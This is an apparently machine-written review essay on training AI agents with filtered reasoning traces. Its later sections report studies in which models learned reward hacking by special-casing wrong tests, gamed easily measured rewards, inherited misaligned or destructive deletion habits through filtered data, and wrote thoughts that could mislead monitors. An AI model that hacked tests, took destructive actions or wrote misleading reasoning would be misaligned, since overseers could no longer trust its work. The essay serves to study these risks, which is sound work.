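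The same robot can follow its thought in one situation and appear to ignore it in another. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the robot could usually work out what to do from the instruction and images. In earlier tests by Trinh and colleagues, also with correct instructions, wrong objects in the thought lowered scores by 19.3 points on the tasks that share a scene, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene or the type of task reveals more about what to do. A test with 100 episodes could easily miss a loss that small. In 2026 experiments, *Breaking the Chain* also found that a model's response to edited intermediate steps depends on whether the original input offers another way to reach the answer.

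The maze grid also contains everything needed to choose the best move, but that isn't enough if the model can't work out the move in one pass. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.34, little better than guessing among four directions. Similarly, the file agents had the full history but still needed thoughts to work out the locks.

The outputs also differ. The maze agent answers with one of four words, and the inserted sentence contains the word it should choose. The robot must turn a sentence into ten movements of seven numbers each. "Release" specifies only one of the seven, the gripper command, and not how the arm should move or turn. But this difference can't explain why the gripper itself moved against the stated intention more often than with it. Task completion is also a less sensitive measure than a forced choice, which registers every change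 of preference. A robot that makes one odd movement can correct it at the next turn and still finish the task.

A click on a screen falls between these cases. If the page has one prominent button, the agent is like the robot with a clear instruction. If the right menu depends on three earlier screens, the agent is more like the one keeping track of locks. It is easy to name a button in a thought, but harder to give its exact position in pixels.

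### Steps that need no thought

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, show how many actions an agent can learn to take without writing anything first. They studied an assistant for a simulated online shop that calls tools to search for products or look up orders. Their training method is itself a form of outcome filtering with a charge for length. Each sampled response earns

*r* = **1**(correct tool call) − α · *s* · |*t*|,

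where *s* is the share of samples for that request that are correct and |*t*| is the number of sentences in the thought. With α = 0.01, ten sentences cost 0.1 on a request that the model always gets right, and 0.02 on one it gets right a fifth of the time. The filter favours responses with high rewards, so short thoughts win on easy requests.

After this training, one version of Qwen3-8B wrote a thought for only 6.1% of responses and made 89.2% of its tool calls correctly. Another wrote one for 4.2% and made 88.0% correctly. The original model, with thinking switched on, wrote a thought every time and was no more accurate than these two. Ordinary fine-tuning gave slightly higher accuracy than either retrained version, but with much longer outputs.

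The original model's thoughts did still influence its actions, because accuracy fell substantially when Ge and colleagues switched them off without retraining. The model depended on its thoughts for actions that it could learn to take without them. A developer should therefore train a model without thoughts to find out whether a recorded step needs one, but has to intervene on a particular model to find out whether that model uses its thoughts.

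For agents that operate screens, whether a thought is needed depends on which part of the action is hard. In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small agents with and without thoughts. The agents without thoughts were slightly better at locating a named element on the screen, but significantly worse on AndroidControl, where an agent also has to choose what to do. Zhang, Gao and Xu, by contrast, tested commercial models on the same phone recordings and found that reasoning made almost no difference to the overall match rate. Lian and colleagues trained separate agents for each condition, which may account for the difference. Their result suggests that a thought may help an agent choose the Filter button even if it doesn't help the agent work out the coordinates of the click.

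### What one match can show

A match shows which action the model took after one thought. It can't establish by itself that the thought influenced the action, because that requires comparing what the model does after at least two thoughts. A match is evidence of influence only if the developer also knows how often the model takes the same action without the thought.

Suppose that either the thought decides the click, and this thought leads to the recorded button 95% of the time, or the model ignores the thought and clicks as it would without one. If the model clicks the recorded button 90% of the time without a thought, a match multiplies the odds that the thought decides the click by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence. If it does so only 5% of the time, a match multiplies those odds by 19. Real cases lie between the two possibilities, and a thought may help through its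 length, but the calculation shows why a match on an obvious button is such weak evidence that the thought influenced the action.

Measuring how much a thought affects the action takes little extra computation, because the developer already has the thoughts, and writing them takes most of the computation. For each kept trace, the developer can have the checkpoint compute the probability of the recorded action with the thought, without it, and with a thought from another sample instead. If the probability drops sharply both when the thought is removed and when it is replaced, the checkpoint uses the content of the thought. Repeating the test without the sentence that names the button would show whether the rest of the thought affects the action. For a click, the developer has to add up the probability over positions inside the button, or sample several clicks and count how many land inside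 it.

The result of such a test applies only to the checkpoint that wrote the thoughts. The model trained on those thoughts has different weights and may rely on its own thoughts to a different degree, so the developer has to repeat the test after training.

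## Whether training on kept traces improves reasoning

A model trained on kept traces can improve in three ways. It can give more correct answers, or take more correct actions, on tasks like those in its training data. It can write sounder thoughts. It can also do better on unfamiliar tasks, such as operating a program that never appeared in the recordings. Papers often call any of these an improvement in reasoning, but one can occur without the others. For example, an agent might learn to click Filter on every shopping page while still writing, as in sample B, that the list shows only waterproof jackets, and be no better at using a spreadsheet.

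The conclusions an improvement supports also depend on the comparison. If a trained model beats the untrained one, the correct actions in the training data may explain the whole gain. To measure what the thoughts add, a developer has to compare the trained model with one trained on the same actions without thoughts, and to measure what the filter adds, with one trained on unfiltered thoughts.

### Gains over training on answers alone

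Zelikman and colleagues compared STaR with ordinary fine-tuning on answers, starting from the same 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, STaR scored 72.5% and the answers-only model 60.0%. A model about 30 times larger, also trained only on answers, scored 73.0%. On addition of two numbers of up to five digits, STaR scored 89.5% and the answers-only model 76.3%. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 10.7% and 5.8%.

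Zelikman and colleagues put worked examples in front of the questions during fine-tuning as well as during sampling, and part of the gain on CommonsenseQA depended on this. When the examples were left out of fine-tuning, the version of STaR that uses only blind rationales scored 60.9%, almost the same as training on answers alone. The full version, which adds rationales written with the answer visible, still scored 69.9%. This result weakens the case for thought bootstrapping, which relies on blind samples.

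A broader test found that training on rationales often lowers accuracy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 datasets and kept only those that led to the correct answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with the rationales and once with only the answers. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets. The datasets included easier tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or recognising a paraphrase. Rationales tended to help more where the model trained only on answers did badly. They still lowered accuracy on some tasks when stronger models wrote them and when other models were trained on them.

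Clicking an obvious button probably has more in common with judging sentiment than with mathematics. Lian and colleagues found that agents without thoughts were slightly better at locating a named element, which fits this pattern. Kept thoughts could therefore help on some recorded steps and do harm on others.

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted 3,000 tasks on six websites, writing a thought before each action. A judging model, given hints about what a successful result should look like, approved 2,322 of the runs. Lù and Reddy then trained a 9-billion-parameter student on different versions of the data and tested it on 381 new tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same websites.

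| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Approved runs with full thoughts | 41.5% |
| Approved runs without thoughts | 33.6% |
| Approved runs, thoughts cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Approved runs, thoughts cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| All runs with full thoughts | 37.0% |

Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 7.9 points, about three quarters of the improvement over the untrained model. The thoughts helped, but this result doesn't show why. A student trained without thoughts presumably also acts without writing any, so it loses both what the thoughts teach and the extra computation that writing them allows. Cutting the thoughts short lowered the score more than removing them did. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

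Training on runs judged successful doesn't guarantee that the student improves. Lù and Reddy also trained the student on successful runs that the same teacher produced with a larger thinking budget. The student then completed only 24.4% of tasks, fewer than before training. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only a summary, which left the student less to learn from. The runs themselves may also have differed, so the thoughts may not explain the whole drop.

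### Whether the written reasoning becomes sounder

None of those scores depends on whether the thoughts are true. Zelikman and colleagues checked STaR's rationales on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. They asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. Since both answers were correct, this suggests that the writing had improved.

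The workers were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to ones written by people. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to collect good explanations from people, and don't take it as a sign of human-level reasoning. The preference also suggests that the rankings partly reflect how clearly a rationale is written. Some of the model's rationales for correct answers were circular. They consisted of a property the answer must have, an unexplained claim that one option had it, and the conclusion that this option was correct.

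Wen and colleagues developed a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem gives the correct answer. Models trained with outcome rewards do better than untrained models on a single attempt, but the untrained models often catch up or overtake them when *K* is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the untrained models' correct answers are lucky.

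Suppose a model gives *G* responses to a problem, of which *C* have a correct answer and *D* have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Then

Pass@*K* = 1 − (*G* − *C* choose *K*) / (*G* choose *K*), and

CoT-Pass@*K* = 1 − (*G* − *D* choose *K*) / (*G* choose *K*).

If 4 of 10 responses have the correct answer but only 1 of those has correct reasoning, Pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

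Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model with a version trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the untrained model could solve most problems within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. The training data consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, like those in AIME. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can make reasoning sounder on new problems, but only on problems similar to those used in training.

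The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reported three scores, which counted a solution if the judge approved it at least once, in most checks or in every check. They also reviewed some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand.

The trained model's lead is unlikely to come from the judge occasionally approving flawed reasoning. With hundreds of attempts per problem, such errors would mostly help the untrained model, which had more flawed solutions for the judge to approve by mistake. A bias against brief solutions is harder to rule out. If the judge rejected valid solutions for leaving out steps, it would penalise whichever model wrote more tersely, and repeating the check wouldn't help because every check would share the bias.

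In their own training run, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within the first 20 steps. On the hardest training questions, which the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts, the share of answers that were correct rose faster than the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore have overestimated how quickly the reasoning was improving.

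Accuracy and soundness can move in opposite directions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded one version for correct final answers, another for the share of its steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, and a third for a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces |
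|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps alone gave the most correct answers and the fewest valid traces, although the paper's abstract attributes more valid steps to this reward. The model wrote much longer solutions, which left more room for contradictions. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so the ranking could change in a larger test. Still, only 10 of the 45 traces were valid, far fewer than the untrained model's 25, while accuracy nearly doubled.

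### What happens when developers change the filter

If unsound traces that pass the filter do harm, removing them should help. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), using puzzles with invented rules such as "Every wumpus is feisty." Each question has a true-or-false answer, so a guess is right half the time. β is therefore about 0.5, so a correct answer can at most double the odds that the reasoning is sound.

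Their tool, LogicGuide, connects the model to a program that checks proofs. The model first translates the puzzle's assumptions into formal logic. To draw a conclusion, it must then choose from the program's list of conclusions that follow from those assumptions in one step. The program can't check whether the translation is right, but mistranslations usually left the model unable to reach any answer. Only 1.6% of the guided solutions formally proved a wrong answer.

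Poesia and colleagues then ran two rounds of STaR with a 13-billion-parameter model, using 200 puzzles. They compared three sets of training traces:

- *All correct answers without the tool.* Training on these brought no meaningful improvement.
- *All correct answers with the tool.* Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these traces began with valid steps but ended in a guess.
- *Only answers that the tool had certified.* Accuracy reached as much as 86%.

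The certified traces are a subset of the correct traces with the tool, so better selection outweighed the loss of data. This is the clearest evidence that lucky traces can limit a model's improvement. However, the puzzles were chosen so that lucky traces would be common, and few on-screen tasks allow anyone to certify a thought this way.

Keeping more correct traces can also do harm. But Setlur, Garg and colleagues found a benefit from keeping a few per problem in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They first trained models on mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the trained model and kept up to four varied ones with the correct answer. Training on these worked as well as training on twice as much data from the stronger models. The kept solutions were closer to what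 the base model would write, so it could learn them with less memorisation.

The advantage faded when Setlur and colleagues kept the set of problems fixed, at 8,000 or 16,000, and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 128,000. Performance levelled off, and on grade-school mathematics it eventually got worse. They attribute this to spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany correct answers in the data without being a reason for them. Repeating solutions that contain wrong or irrelevant steps teaches the model to rely on those steps. A developer who makes many attempts at the same recorded steps and keeps every match is also adding solutions without adding problems.

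Their remedy uses the wrong answers that a filter discards. In each failed solution, they look for the first step from which the model can no longer be expected to recover. They train the model to prefer a correct solution to the failed one cut off at that step. This improved performance as much as training on eight times as many correct solutions. Contrasting whole solutions, without locating the mistake, brought little benefit as the data grew.

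In *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), training only on traces with correct answers seems to have worked less well than training on all of them. To shorten a model's reasoning, Fan and colleagues took its own solutions to 1,000 difficult problems, trimmed them, and trained the model on the result. Of these traces, 421 had correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, while the model trained on the 421 scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that traces with wrong answers still teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking intermediate results.

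The experiment can't support that conclusion by itself. The unfiltered set is more than twice as large, and the filter also removed most of the long attempts at hard problems. Training on 421 traces chosen at random would have shown how much of the difference came from size. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are 2 and 6 problems. The scores also vary a lot between measurements. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, what appears to be the same method scored 32.7% on HMMT 2025, slightly below the filtered model's score, instead of 53.3%.

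The next table shows this comparison alongside others of training on all traces versus only the successful ones. Among these, Slinko and colleagues used runs on software problems, and Mahdavi and colleagues used unaided attempts at mathematics problems.

| Study | Share of traces removed by the filter | All traces | Successful traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and Reddy, web tasks | 23% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
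| Slinko and colleagues, software problems | 50% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| Fan and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 58% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Fan and colleagues, HMMT 2025 | 58% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, AIME 2024–2026 | 69% | 60.6% | 59.9% |

Filtering helped only when it removed half of the data or less. A trade-off between data quality and quantity would produce this pattern, although the studies differ in many other ways and some of the differences in results are small enough to be chance. Slinko and colleagues' successful runs also made slightly better training data than an equal number of failed ones. Selecting for correct outcomes therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage, which a developer can lose by discarding too much data.

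### Tasks unlike those in the training data

Unfamiliar tasks are a harder test because a model can't solve them by repeating what it has memorised. In a further STaR experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training problems. The model then solved many sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, although it had never trained on numbers that long. Addition suits an outcome filter unusually well. A mistake in the written working nearly always makes the answer wrong, so nearly all the kept working is sound. The same procedure also applies to numbers of any length.

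Poesia and colleagues tested whether reasoning learned on logic puzzles carries over to ordinary language. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions from law and business school admission exams. The original model scored 52.5%. Training on solutions selected only by their answers raised the score to 58.3%, and training on solutions written with LogicGuide, which checked their steps, raised it to 65%. The model had no access to LogicGuide during the test and never tried to use it. With only 120 training examples, though, another sample of solutions might have given a different result.

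Lù and Reddy's web agent improved on four benchmarks outside its training websites. The largest gain was on WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The agent completed 51.5% of the simpler tasks there, up from 33.3%. On longer ServiceNow tasks, its success rate rose from 2.2% to 9.7%. More than half of the additional successes on the simpler tasks came from ordering items from a catalogue, where its success rate rose from 57.8% to 96.7%. It still completed only 1.7% of the tasks that involve filtering a list. The training websites included an online shop, so the agent may have applied a familiar routine to a new interface, which is useful but narrower than a general improvement in reasoning.

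In these comparisons, Lù and Reddy tested only the untrained agent and the one trained on full thoughts from approved runs. They tested removing the thoughts and the filter only on WebArena, so the gains elsewhere can't be attributed to either. An agent trained on the same clicks without thoughts might also have become better at ordering laptops.

### Training on wrong or swapped traces

Training a model on deliberately corrupted traces directly tests whether their content matters. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large model on long worked solutions. Using solutions with wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered its accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. They conclude that the model learns mainly from how one step leads to the next, and much less from whether each step is right.

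In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces that record each step of a standard search algorithm. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check every step. Models trained on correct traces did better than models trained on solutions alone, but they often wrote invalid traces before correct solutions. The researchers also trained models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes, keeping the correct path as the answer. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

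A swapped trace contains no useful information about the maze the model is solving, so the model can't have found the path by following it. The trace might still have helped just by its length, or predicting traces during training might have taught the model something general about mazes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the solutions may only have taught it to work longer and check its work, which it could learn almost as well from solutions with wrong numbers.

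Higher accuracy after training on traces is therefore not evidence that the traces were sound, or that the model uses the reasoning in its own traces. Lù and Reddy's 7.9-point difference shows that the student benefited from having thoughts in its training data. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the content of those thoughts, because that would require a comparison with a student trained on thoughts taken from other steps.

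The content of a trace can still matter. Certified traces clearly beat merely correct ones on the logic puzzles. Mouseli and Moayedi's file agent also needed thoughts about its own episode to keep track of the locks, although it hadn't trained on swapped thoughts and so hadn't learned to manage without accurate ones. Training may succeed with almost any text between question and answer if the model can find the answer internally, but swapped traces should fail when the model needs the text to carry intermediate results.

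Swapped traces would be a serious problem for anyone monitoring an agent. A model trained on them can act correctly while its thoughts describe some other screen, and this error would not show up in its success rate.

### The comparison that agents still need

None of these studies isolates the effect of the step-by-step filter used for UI-TARS. Lù and Reddy's judge approved or rejected whole runs, and the other experiments with filters mostly used questions with written answers.

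A suitable experiment would train several agents on the same recorded steps, with the same screenshots and the recorded actions as targets, and vary only the thoughts.

| Thought before the recorded action | What a comparison with blind, matching thoughts would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether having thoughts helps |
| A blind thought, chosen without looking at its action | Whether selecting by the action helps |
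| A thought written to explain the recorded action | Whether hiding the action helps |
| A matching thought from a different step | Whether the content of the thoughts helps |
| A matching thought that a reliable judge also found sound | Whether unsound thoughts that pass the filter do harm |

Every agent would need the same number of steps, or the experiment would repeat the weakness of *Hint Tuning*. The simplest way to ensure this is to use only steps where some samples matched and others didn't. With eight samples per step, nearly every step with a match rate of 50% would qualify, but only about a third of those with a rate of 5% or 95%. The results would therefore mainly reflect steps of medium difficulty. The thoughts should also have similar lengths.

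In the second row of the table, the developer may attach the recorded click on Filter to a sampled thought containing a plan to search. An agent trained on such pairs might do worse because its thoughts and actions disagree, even if the thoughts are as sound as the matching ones. Comparing samples A and B avoids this problem because both lead to the recorded click and only B misdescribes the page. The last row makes that comparison across the whole dataset.

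The developer would then measure all three outcomes. For correct actions, the test should check whether the agents complete whole tasks, in addition to whether they match recorded steps. For soundness, people or a strong judge should compare the agents' thoughts with the screenshots without knowing which agent wrote them. For unfamiliar tasks, the test should use programs absent from the recordings. It should also include runs where the agent must recover from its own mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that agent data reduced to clean successes loses failures, retries and recoveries. Matching has a similar gap, because every sample starts from a screen that the person reached.

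The test would have to be large. If agents complete about 40% of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires roughly 4,000 test tasks per agent, or fewer if all the agents attempt the same ones. WebArena's test set has 381 tasks. Each version also needs several training runs, since Slinko and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift a result by about a point. This is expensive, but a developer who samples several thoughts per step already has much of the data, including both the matches and the mismatches.

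## Unwanted habits that pass the filter

A filter that compares actions lets through any feature of a thought that doesn't lower the chance of a match. The feature might be one of the model's styles, preoccupations, or dispositions. Suppose the checkpoint, given the shopping page, generates the thought "The user probably won't check whether the jacket is waterproof, so I only need the price limit." It then clicks Filter, which matches the known action, so the pair enters the training data.

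Clicking Filter is equally consistent with a careful agent and a careless one, so this attitude may not reduce matches at all. Even if it lowered the match rate from 0.9 to 0.7, filtering would reduce its share of the thoughts only from 10% to 8%. Such a habit doesn't have to involve a wrong step in the task, unlike the spurious correlations that Setlur and colleagues describe.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

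Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a habit can pass a filter on outcomes and then change what a model does. They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. Each of their programming problems came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one wrong test required a function that finds the smallest of three numbers to return 20 when given 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, for instance with an extra rule for that input.

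They made the training data in three steps.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a thought and a program for each problem. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a request, told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, used a judging model to remove any remaining hacks, and inspected the result by hand. They caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and ended up with 146 examples.
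3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt deleted.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. But when the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the hack rate fell.

They explain this by the tests' continued presence in the thoughts. In half of the thoughts in the training data, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. For the smallest-number problem, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote a correct program. In another example, it planned to return the first number in certain cases, but its program returned the true maximum. Training on such thoughts with the system prompt deleted teaches the model to think about special-casing when nobody has asked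 for it, and on some new problems it writes a program that special-cases the tests.

The effect depends on how often a model hacked before this training. Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For those two, the honest programs probably mattered more than the suspicious thoughts. But in every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

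Azarbal and colleagues did not train the model on the programs alone, so the thoughts are the most likely cause of the effect, though this is unproven. Some commenters on the post expected the effect to disappear in that test, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. Another commenter objected to the claim that honest examples with the prompt deleted caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The prompt in the ordinary training asked for hacks, so that training did less to teach the model to hack without being asked. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

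### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

The same technique can reduce bad behaviour if the prompts differ in the opposite direction. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, sampled responses with a prompt that discouraged a misbehaviour and trained on them with a prompt that permitted it. In one experiment, they had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 responses to each request and trained on the ones that scored best on an easily gamed measure, such as a keyword count. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. Training with a more permissive prompt than the sampling prompt reduced gaming below its original level. The method also made some models slightly worse at following instructions.

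Thoughts can also make training on bad answers less harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to prompts that asked for them. This kind of training can produce a model that misbehaves only when something in the context resembles its training. Including the reasoning reduced the problem, perhaps because thoughts such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" gave the bad answer a harmless explanation. So two datasets with the same answers can teach different behaviour if the reasoning before those answers differs.

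A filter that misses even a few bad outcomes can also lead to reward hacking if the agent later goes through reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples and then rewarded them for passing a test they could cheat on. Hacks in 5% of the examples were enough to make most of the models start reward hacking.

### Traits in data that doesn't mention them

A person reading Azarbal and colleagues' examples could have noticed many of the suspicious thoughts. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data with no visible sign of it. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it produce unrelated data, filtered the data, and trained a student model on what was left. For example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

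Cloud and colleagues' experiment with reasoning traces is closer to the method used for agents. The teacher was misaligned: it tended to give harmful or deceptive responses. A student trained on its filtered chains of thought became misaligned too (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*). In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only if the two came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*).

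A short calculation shows why a shared base could matter. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change δ, so its weights are θ₀ + δ. For an input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

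Δ = η Σₓ *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)δ, and therefore δ · Δ = η Σₓ |*J*(*x*)δ|² ≥ 0,

where η is the size of the step. The student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves along with it whenever the change affects the outputs at all, even if those outputs are only numbers. If the student started from different weights, its *J* would be different and the result wouldn't follow. The calculation covers only small changes and unfiltered outputs, and a shift in the weights may be too small to affect behaviour.

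Other researchers have looked inside the model for how habits pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Blank and colleagues that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. The paper also raises the objection that students in the owl experiments may have acquired the concept of an owl rather than the teacher's liking for owls. That explanation is harder to apply to *Beyond Owls* (2026), where students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

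The effect has appeared in many kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced it in eight new fine-tuning tasks. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, although only two of five traits transferred strongly.

How much misalignment transfers depends on the data. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to misbehave, and 83.3% of its test responses were misaligned. A student trained on this teacher's answers to everyday requests, after a judging model had removed the misaligned ones, gave misaligned responses 57.6% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time. Thoughts about a spreadsheet may resemble the mathematics more than the everyday requests, but nobody has measured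 how much misalignment they transfer.

### Objections to subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. In the experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

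How often the student showed the teacher's preference also depended on the system prompt. One student was a Qwen model fine-tuned at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

This is a strong objection to treating subliminal learning as a general law. It is less reassuring for developers, because many use LoRA and an agent usually runs with the same system prompt it had in training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public.

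Vo and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a single test that finds no unwanted habit. They passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten models, each trained from the same base on numbers its predecessor generated. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the default system prompt, the tenth never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction. Two of the three chains came from teachers chosen because more of their data passed the filter, so the rates aren't typical.

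### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the closest experiment on agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks that required deleting something, such as a spam account. The resulting teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

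They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual logins, where it could delete something or choose a milder action. In one version, the student only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate first, and a simulated system carried out its actions. There were two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions.

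| Agent | Destructive choice in a plan | Destructive choice when acting | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the increase in the first column came from learning from terse plans, which made students commit to an action at once, rather than from anything to do with deletion. When students could investigate first, the control students behaved much like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not.

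The size of the effect is uncertain, because the rate of destructive choices in a plan was 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% across three training runs. For a Qwen student of the Llama teacher, the rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of its three runs fell well below the original rate, so this is weak evidence for transfer between model families.

A second model checked the remaining plans for any hint of deletion and removed 1 of 1,200, but the habit still transferred. Dang and colleagues couldn't find how it transferred. They suggest that the filter may have introduced a signal, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the student saw. Checking the remaining examples one at a time can't detect a pattern in what was removed. Larger models showed the effect even when the filter kept most of their plans, so the effect doesn't require heavy filtering.

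### When a checkpoint writes its own training thoughts

In UI-TARS, an early checkpoint of the agent generates the thoughts that later versions are trained on. The teacher and student therefore share a base model, which is when subliminal learning is most likely. None of these experiments selected an agent's thoughts by matching recorded actions, so applying their results to UI-TARS is an inference.

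Sharing a base also offers some protection. If a model trains on an unselected sample of its own thoughts, in the same context that produced them, the average gradient is

Σₜ *p*(*t* | *x*) · ∇log *p*(*t* | *x*) = ∇ Σₜ *p*(*t* | *x*) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A habit that doesn't affect matches therefore gets no push in either direction on average, although many passes over a small dataset can still cause drift. The habit persists, but the filter gives it no reason to grow.

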